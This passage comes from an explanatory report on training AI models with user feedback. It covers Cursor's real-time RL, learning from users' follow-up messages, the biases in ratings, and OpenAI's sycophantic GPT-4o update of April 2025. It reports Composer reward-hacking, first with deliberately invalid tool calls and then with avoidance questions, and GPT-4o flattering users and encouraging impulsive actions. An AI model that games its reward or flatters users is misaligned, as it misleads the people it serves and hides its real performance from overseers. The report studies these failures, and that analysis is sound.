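In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, the model behind its programming agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
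3. It adjusts the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before replies fell 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error, so it's hard to tell how certain the two smaller improvements are.

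The training also produced two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, which Composer often makes, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

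Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch, because real users complain when they don't get what they need. That is plausible when an agent stops editing files, but less convincing when it writes code with a hidden security flaw, which may earn a good reward and stay in the codebase for months.

The fast updates haven't replaced larger releases. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes two later named versions, Composer 2 and 2.5, both built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

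### Learning from the user's next message

In-context learning can also supply the training signal. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that a model often gives a better answer after reading the user's complaint. Their method trains the model to be more likely to give that answer before anyone complains.

In the February 1900 example, the method would work like this:

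1. The model answers 29.
2. The user writes that 1900 was not a leap year.
3. The program adds this message to the original question, labeled as a future message that should guide the answer.
4. The same model calculates how likely each token of its old reply is with this hint. It doesn't write a new reply.
5. The program compares these probabilities with the original ones and adjusts the weights. Tokens that the hint made more likely become more likely without it, and the others become less likely.

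The signal for each token is

A = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

If the hint lowers the probability of "29" from 70% to 5%, then A = ln(0.05 / 0.70) ≈ −2.6, and training makes "29" less likely. If the user instead asks about the weather, the probabilities hardly change, so A is close to zero and training on the message barely changes the model.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained on 14,000 old conversations rather than live ones. These came from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. The researchers repeated the training with 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model.

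| Test | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so an increase of 1.1 points means about six more correct answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. Training Qwen3-4B only to copy the replies in the logs lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' follow-up messages.

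The method adapted to a single user much faster. Another model simulated a user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly replies and commented on every answer. After 50 exchanges, or about three updates at 16 exchanges per batch, a judge that considered only style preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original over 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 exchanges, Qwen3-4B soon reversed its style. Real users comment less often and less clearly, so adaptation would probably take longer.

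The method also cannot independently check whether the user is right. If the model had correctly answered 28 and the user insisted on 29, training could make the correct answer less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behavior in this way.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that keeps training a model while people use it, updating the weights after every 16 samples. They simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher with different style preferences, and counted the sessions until the model's first reply suited each user three times in a row. When the three shared one model, weight updates took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 for Mem0, a system that only stores notes. When each user had a separate model, weight updates took about as many sessions as Mem0 (15.0 versus 15.1).

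### When nightly learning helps and when it fails

These experiments were short, but *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models through up to a year of nightly updates. In most runs, Qwen3-0.6B attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, the system trained a small set of additional weights on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as successful.

The first experiment compared several judges. The scores, out of 100, come from shopping tasks that the model never trained on.

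| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| A program that knew the true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself, without hearing the user | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

When the model judged its own work, it improved for about a week and then got worse. Five runs in which the model acted as judge after hearing from the user continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5. The model mainly learned the basic skill of completing a purchase, not how to choose better products.

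Kongsilp then made the simulated users more polite and used a separate model to classify their reactions. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. The separate model had misclassified one to three polite goodbyes as successes, for example when a user thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything.

An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though nearly all the attempts they learned from had succeeded. These runs learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp couldn't establish whether that caused the decline.

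In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order, and often thanked it after a failure. As a result, 80% of the conversations the agent learned from were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days.

Even learning from true outcomes lowered its score, to 13%. About three quarters of the successes came from airline tasks, and the model got better at those but worse at retail and phone support. Correct feedback can still make a model worse overall if it covers some tasks much more than others. These results come from only three runs per condition with simulated customers, so the exact figures may not carry over to real products.

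The number of examples per update probably matters as much as the time between updates. In the shop, runs that used a reader learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one mistake could dominate the training. Cursor's Tab model handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so a few accidental clicks would hardly matter. But a large batch doesn't help if many users make the same error, such as thanking an assistant for an answer they don't realize is wrong.

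### What a user could notice

The systems in this section differ enormously in speed.

| System | Time between updates |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 to 3x | About 10 months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 10 weeks on average |
| Kongsilp's shopping model | 1 day |
| Composer | About 5 hours |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| OpenClaw-RL | 16 samples |

If a chat assistant were updated once every 60 minutes and a user started a 20-minute conversation at a random time, the chance of an update arriving during the conversation would be 20/60, or about 33%.

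| Updates | Average wait for the next one | Chance of one during a 20-minute chat |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 days | 0.05% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 1.4% |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 33% |

Because the product sends the whole conversation with each request, a conversation could switch to the new version between two replies. A company could prevent this by keeping each conversation on the version it started with.

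With monthly updates, users might notice a sudden change in tone or ability and could compare their impressions with the release notes. Individual daily updates would be harder to notice, though an assistant might handle a familiar task differently from one week to the next. With hourly updates, two replies to the same message could come from different versions of the model, and the user couldn't easily tell whether a difference came from an update or from the usual randomness in replies.

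Even so, users might not notice the effect of their own feedback. If someone gives the answer 29 a thumbs-down and asks again an hour later, the probability of getting 29 might have fallen only from 70% to 69.99%, because their rating is one of perhaps millions in the update. It could fall much further if thousands of people reported the same mistake.

### Is faster better?

The strongest technical reason for fast updates is that they keep the training data fresh. Once a model changes, old reactions no longer show how users respond to its current behavior. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on outdated reactions increases the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Fast updates also let Cursor correct a faulty reward within hours.

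But some methods don't need fresh data. Kleine Buening and colleagues achieved modest gains with old conversations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shuster and colleagues found that feedback collected with models with 3 billion weights also helped improve one with 175 billion.

Fast updates leave less time to detect a problem in live use. Suppose users send a dissatisfied follow-up after 10% of replies, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10.3%. It would need about 157,000 replies from each version. At 500,000 replies per version per day, the test would take 7.5 hours, and a company on Composer's five-hour schedule would already have released the next version. A product with more traffic could finish this test sooner, but it couldn't detect slow effects any faster. If a change makes people stop using the assistant after a month, the company will have released 144 more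 updates before it can measure the effect.

Small losses can also add up. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy each time they rebuilt their compressed model file to make room for new facts. Accuracy fell all five times, by an average of 0.80 points, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance. If every five-hour update made an assistant 0.1% worse, it would be about 13% worse after a month. A company can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

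A slow schedule doesn't guarantee safety, since OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. But OpenAI had only one update to withdraw. If it had updated the model every five hours, about 14 more updates could have followed in the three days before the rollback began, each trained partly on reactions to an already faulty model.

Fast updating therefore suits products where users soon find out whether the result is good. A programmer can run the code and undo a bad edit within minutes, but someone who asks about a tax rule may thank the assistant straight away and discover the mistake a year later.

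## How well do ratings measure the quality of an answer?

Ratings alone are a poor measure of how often an assistant answers well. Few users rate answers, those who do aren't typical, and they often judge a reply before they know whether it worked. But users notice faults that automated evaluation misses, and their feedback is more useful when it includes a reason.

### Few replies get a rating

Over nine weeks in 2025, 372 software developers at Google sent about 36,000 messages to an internal coding assistant. They rated only about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%, as Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) report in *Reading Between the Lines*. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to detect praise or frustration in the developers' own messages. It found one or the other in about 8% of the messages, mostly frustration. In a check of 150 messages, its labels matched human readers'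 labels 75% of the time.

Au (2026), who has worked on product feedback for two decades, writes in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources* that people often respond to only a fraction of a percent of requests for feedback.

Typed feedback is more common in public chat logs too. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M for *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* and found feedback in 77, about a third. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations with several exchanges, and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues also counted rephrased requests.

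Products can get more ratings by asking for them. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for cooking and do-it-yourself tasks on Amazon's Alexa devices. The assistant asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation, and users gave one in 16.7% of 30,000 conversations.

| Signal | Where | How often |
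|---|---|---|
| Heart | Meta AI | 0.1% of replies |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of replies |
| Praise or frustration in a message | Google's coding assistant | 8% of messages |
| Typed satisfaction or dissatisfaction | WildChat | 12.8% of longer conversations |
| Rating on request | Alexa task assistant | 16.7% of conversations |
| Typed feedback, including rephrased requests | LMSYS-Chat-1M | About a third of conversations |

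A company with enough traffic can still collect plenty of ratings. The bigger problem is that the replies people rate may differ from the ones they don't.

### Who clicks, and when

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad, and every user can tell the difference. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click, the company gets 9 thumbs-ups and 5 thumbs-downs. The approval rate in its log is

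9 / (9 + 5) ≈ 64%,

although 90% of the replies were good. In general, if p is the true share of good replies, and a and b are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who click, then

approval = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When there are both good and bad replies, this equals p only if a = b.

With 14 clicks, the 64% estimate has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A million replies would produce 14,000 clicks and cut the margin to less than one point, but the estimate would still be 64%.

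Approval rates can still help a company compare two versions of an assistant if users' clicking habits stay the same, but a new version may change those habits. Suppose a friendlier version writes only 880 good replies per 1,000, but 2% of satisfied users now click thumbs-up. The expected count would be 17.6 thumbs-ups and 6 thumbs-downs, so approval would rise from 64% to 75% even though quality had fallen.

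Real logs don't show how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate a reply. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations that may weaken users' own judgment, reports that 75.7% of ratings in samples of rated Claude conversations were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate a reply, a 75% approval rate means that users liked 75% of replies. That share rises to 94% if dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate, and falls to 60% if satisfied users are twice as likely. The study warns against comparing rates among rated conversations with rates in ordinary traffic.

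The direction of the bias may depend on the type of feedback. These Claude users gave about three thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model search LMSYS-Chat-1M for typed feedback, it found about 15 negative messages for every positive one. Their explanation is that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it is less useful. In the Alexa study, ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so most people with mild opinions may not have given a rating.

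Some groups are also more likely to give feedback than others. In the survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu, daily ChatGPT users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak. Among 78 respondents who hadn't used any of the feedback options, the most common reason was not knowing about them (34.6%).

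### What a click measures

Even a typical user may not be rating accuracy. Au describes usability studies in which researchers asked people why they had given negative feedback. Some disliked the look of a result, others were angry at a different product, and a few had misread the scale or clicked by accident.

Accidental clicks mostly add random noise to ratings, but disappointment biases them systematically. Suppose a user finds February 29, 1900 as a birth date in an English family record and asks the assistant to confirm that the date is possible. The assistant correctly answers that it didn't exist in the calendar England used. The user is disappointed because this stalls their research, and clicks thumbs-down.

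In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report two experiments on how people rate advice that tells them what they want to hear. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined being the writer and read an AI reply that either affirmed the writer's behavior or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

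The table shows the average rating with the sycophantic AI relative to the other one.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The first experiment varied whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, and the results held for both styles.

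For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides some evidence that the flattering advice was worse. In the second experiment, nobody outside the conflict could establish who was right, and some participants may have been right. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. But the experiments show that people can rate an answer higher because they like what it says.

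In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar conflict between accuracy and approval. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different system prompts and tested its accuracy while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. With a prompt that put accuracy before agreement, 81.9% of the final answers were correct, compared with 59.6% without a special prompt and 8.7% with a prompt requiring strong agreement. On a knowledge test without such pressure, the model scored 53% to 54% regardless of the prompt.

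Another 200 people discussed three policy issues, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the most accurate version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the model without a special prompt. Making the model more agreeable than usual didn't raise its ratings.

The people in the study were discussing opinions, and the accuracy scores came from a separate test, so this doesn't show that they knowingly preferred false answers. The prompts may have changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree. A warmer assistant that is just as accurate might avoid the lower ratings, but the study didn't test one.

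### A writing assistant that improved the work and got lower ratings

Effort can also lower a rating. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) report an experiment in which 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with help from GPT-5.3. For the first brief, 153 of them used a version with planning panels. They had to specify the goal and the intended reader, then choose how to divide up the task, before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 had an ordinary chat window next to their document.

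GPT-5.4 scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on qualities such as argument, evidence and feasibility. Briefs written with the panels scored 0.09 points higher on average, a small improvement of about 0.3 standard deviations. Human raters, who scored a sample of 107 briefs from both tasks, found a larger difference of 0.44 points for the first brief. Some of that difference may reflect layout, because briefs written with the panels contained more headings, which the human raters saw but the researchers had removed before GPT-5.4 scored them.

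People who used the panels nevertheless rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the work more demanding.

These ratings weren't necessarily mistaken. The first brief took 28 minutes with the panels and 16 without, so a user could reasonably decide that a slightly better brief wasn't worth the extra time. But participants had used only one version and hadn't received a score for their brief, so they couldn't really make that comparison. A company that kept the higher-rated version would have dropped the panels without learning that they improved the work.

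The panels also had a benefit that appeared after their users had rated the AI's helpfulness. For the second brief, both groups used the ordinary chat window and took about the same time, but the people who had used the panels earlier wrote clearer instructions to the AI, and their briefs scored 0.07 points higher.

### Ratings that come too early

Thumbs ratings have the same timing problem, because users can rate a reply as soon as it is finished, when they may not have run the code, cooked the meal or filed the tax return. Suppose 90 of 100 tax answers look right, but 20 of those 90 later turn out to be wrong. Approval would be 90% if everyone rated immediately, but 70% if they waited until the tax office had checked their returns.

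In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, users also couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, even if they later learned something new.

In the Alexa study, people who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.05 for those who never started one. A good result may have raised the rating, but people may also have given up because the assistant was already doing badly.

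Users can type a message after trying the answer. One developer in the Google study thanked the assistant because its suggestion had "fixed the build error". Such a message is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up given on first reading. It still depends on the user noticing any remaining faults, which Kongsilp's simulated customers couldn't do.

### What users notice and automatic judges miss

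People who read a conversation afterwards often disagree with the user about how well it went. Ferreira and colleagues took 100 rated Alexa conversations, 20 for each rating from 1 to 5, and asked three annotators to rate them from the user's perspective. The annotators' ratings correlated well with one another (0.70) but weakly with the users' (0.24).

The researchers attribute this to stricter annotators, but strictness alone probably doesn't explain it. For the comparison, they treated ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and higher ones as positive. If the annotators had simply rated each conversation one point lower than the user did, the correlation would still have been about 0.67. Users may have rated inconsistently, or known things that weren't in the transcript, such as what they wanted from the conversation.

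Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users have valuable information. They tested this with errors they had planted themselves:

1. They took answers by o3, an OpenAI model, to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic.
2. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, changing one important detail each time. For example, a command that deleted inactive accounts became one that deleted all accounts.
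3. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments a user might make. One explained how to fix the error, one only identified it, and one only stated that the answer was wrong.
4. A model revised the faulty answer, either with a comment or without one.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, checked whether the revision had fixed the planted error.

The table shows how often it had. The results for the two shorter comments come from a sample of 400 faulty answers.

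| Comment | Revised by Gemini 3 Flash | Revised by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More detailed comments helped more, and the smaller model benefited most. The paper also gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B (42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with a full explanation), but the improvement is similar.

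The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of two revisions, one written with the full explanation and one without any comment. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the one written without a comment in 37.8% of cases and the one written with the explanation in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision written with the explanation had fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision just 54.6% of the time.

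The judge seemed to have trouble with the same errors that the revising model couldn't fix on its own. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash compare revisions by Qwen3-8B, where only the revision written with the comment was correct. Gemini chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the error without the comment, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment.

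This could help explain why a reward model in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* often scored answers higher when they were written without the user's complaint. Some complaints may have led to corrections that the reward model didn't detect.

The study is weaker evidence about ordinary users. The simulated comments were always right, because the model that planted each error also wrote the comment about it. To test real feedback, the researchers used 1,000 complaints from public chats, after a filter had rejected about half as matters of personal preference. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint, compared with 70% without it. Qwen3-8B improved from 26% to 53%.

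But in this part of the study, "resolved" meant that the revision had addressed the complaint, whether or not the user was right. An answer that gave in to a mistaken complaint would have counted as a success. This gave the revisions written with the complaint a built-in advantage. The automatic check was also less reliable here. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

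The experiment used comments rather than clicks, and the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down was the comment that the answer is wrong. That comment raised the success rate by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. A real thumbs-down would probably help less, since it sometimes follows a correct answer. The experiment is good evidence that accurate corrections are useful and that automatic judges can overlook them, but it doesn't show how often real users are right.

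### Remedies

The same experiment supports asking users for reasons. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make reasons easier to give. They interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four obstacles, including difficulty verifying the assistant's answers. They then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with six aids to overcome them. Twenty people completed tasks with both FeedbackGPT and ChatGPT and gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. This second experiment was small, and it didn't test whether training on the feedback would produce a better model.

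An assistant can also interview users after a conversation. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that many people gave a perfect 5 when asked for a rating but were more critical in their other answers. When the researchers' software derived ratings from those other answers, it gave many more 1s and 2s. Part of the gap may come from how strictly the software scored, but the interviews also recorded what people disliked.

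Asking for ratings later would give users time to find out whether an answer worked, but many wouldn't respond. When Kewenig and colleagues invited participants to a follow-up survey about three days later, only about half completed it, despite the chance of winning an extra £30. Those who had written better first briefs were somewhat more likely to return, though this could be due to chance because the researchers checked 26 characteristics. The survey tested what people remembered, so it shows how many people are lost by waiting but not whether later ratings are more accurate. Letting users change an earlier rating would reduce this loss.

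A company can also correct for who responds. In the example with 1,000 replies, if it knew that 1% of satisfied and 5% of dissatisfied users clicked, it could divide each count by its click rate:

9 / 0.01 = 900 good replies and 5 / 0.05 = 100 bad ones.

This recovers the true figure of 90%, but the click rates are hard to find out. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and compare their answers with how often they click. This works only if most of the sample answers. If 16.7% answer and 60% of those answers are positive, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 10% to 93%, depending on what those who didn't answer think.

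Companies often have other information about people who don't respond, such as how much they use the product, and can use it to estimate the missing answers. Kewenig and colleagues did this for their memory test. In the original analysis, the odds of remembering the first topic were about 5 times as high for people who had used the planning panels as for those who hadn't, but only about 3 times as high when the estimated answers were included. Such estimates can still be wrong if people don't respond for reasons the company hasn't recorded.

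Expert checks don't depend on which users choose to click, because the company decides which replies the experts read. But they are slow, and experts cannot judge every answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues employed a specialist in code and mathematics as one of their two annotators, but the annotators still lacked the knowledge to judge 16 of 110 revisions of answers with planted errors. In a small trial, people also found it very difficult to choose between two long answers.

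Users' reasons could save the experts time, since checking a specific complaint is usually quicker than searching a long answer for errors. But experts should also read replies that nobody complained about, because users may miss mistakes. If the experts correctly judged 400 randomly chosen replies from the assistant in the example, their estimate would usually be within 3 points of the true 90%, while the 14,000 clicks from a million replies would still give an estimate of 64%.

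## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that caused it to flatter users and go along with bad ideas. The training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said this reward had probably contributed to the problem. But the company had changed several things at once and published no test that separates their effects.

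### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

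OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. Fortune (2025) quotes a line from the old prompt, which an outsider had extracted: "Try to match the user's vibe". An instruction like that may have made the problem worse, but it wasn't the only cause. The newsletter Interconnects notes that OpenAI had also released new model weights.

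On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, it acknowledged that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a screenshot that Fortune describes, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful".

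### What OpenAI changed in the training

OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When these signals conflict, their relative weights determine which reply training favors, as in Meta's experiment with hearts.

The April update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings. This was a fairly reasonable idea, since OpenAI said a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

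Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't explain what this signal measured or how much influence it lost. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. Memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, according to OpenAI, but it has no evidence that memory does so generally.

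The claim about user feedback is plausible because people in experiments rated flattering advice more highly. Interconnects suggests another reason to expect the problem, which is that users judge replies to their own prompts. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in the answer that a hired rater lacks.

### How a flattering reply can win

An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model could give either of two replies:

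| Reply | Primary reward | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user approval has weight w and the primary reward has the remaining weight, 1 − w, the total scores are

- candid: 1.0(1 − w) + 0.3w = 1 − 0.7w;
- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The two are equal when w = 0.4, so the flattering reply wins once user approval has more than 40% of the weight.

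| Weight of user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The primary reward still favors the candid reply in every row, but at 50% it no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome.

Changes that are harmless individually can cross this threshold together. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and a developer adds an approval signal with a weight of 0.4, approval makes up 0.4 / 1.4 ≈ 29% of the total weight, and the candid reply still scores higher. If a second team adds another signal of the same kind and weight, the share rises to 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 44%, and the flattering reply scores higher. Testing either signal alone would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's explanation is similar, but it also includes memory and fresher data, which aren't reward signals and so must have contributed in some other way.

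The threshold also depends on the question. If a user is convinced that February 1900 had 29 days, the correct answer might again score 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.3 on approval, while agreeing with the user scores 0 and 0.9. The wrong answer would then win only if approval had more than 62.5% of the weight. At 50%, training would favor flattery about the business plan but still favor the correct answer about February. A model trained this way could become much more sycophantic in conversations about people's plans without doing worse on factual tests.

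### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's tests of the update before release included offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results were generally good. But none of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI had already discouraged it in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but these hadn't yet become part of the release process.

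The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users and weren't designed for a well-meaning user who gets too much encouragement. A suitable test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, looking at thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and usage patterns. It therefore judged the update partly by the same kind of signal it had used in training. If a model trained to earn thumbs-ups then earns more of them, the training has worked, but the replies haven't necessarily improved.

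The A/B tests could have favored flattery even without the new reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In the A/B tests, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. If one finalist is more flattering than the others, choosing by popularity can select it for that reason.

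Small tests are bad at detecting rare harms, as well as changes in rare reactions such as hearts. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about seven people in a group of 10,000 and 560,000 among 800 million users. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed.

Of OpenAI's checks on the update, the one that didn't use numbers came closest to working. Experienced staff talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some of them found that the update felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

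Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. In either case, the testers had noticed something that the metrics didn't show.

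User feedback helped expose the problem after the release, when people complained in public, described what was wrong and posted examples. Those users may have been different from the people in the A/B tests, or may have grown tired of flattery they had enjoyed at first.

### How much of it was the thumbs?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It could isolate the effect of the thumbs reward by training the same update with and without it and comparing how often the two versions flatter users. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI named would take eight versions. Meta's experiment with hearts better isolated the effect of user feedback, because its three versions differed only in the weight of the heart model.

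Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They write that OpenAI's teams examined how they had made HH and found they gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports the view that user approval was the main problem, but "liked" could cover more than the thumbs buttons.

OpenAI had been using another approval signal. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that a shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A longer version, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", in which ChatGPT showed users two replies millions of times a day and OpenAI trained the model on their choices.

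People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. One person described the effect on ChatGPT's daily users as a "wow" bump. This suggests the training made the model more popular without making it much more capable, at least in the abilities OpenAI measured.

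The version that OpenAI restored is another reason not to blame all the sycophancy on the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too, although OpenAI described its replies as "more balanced". OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

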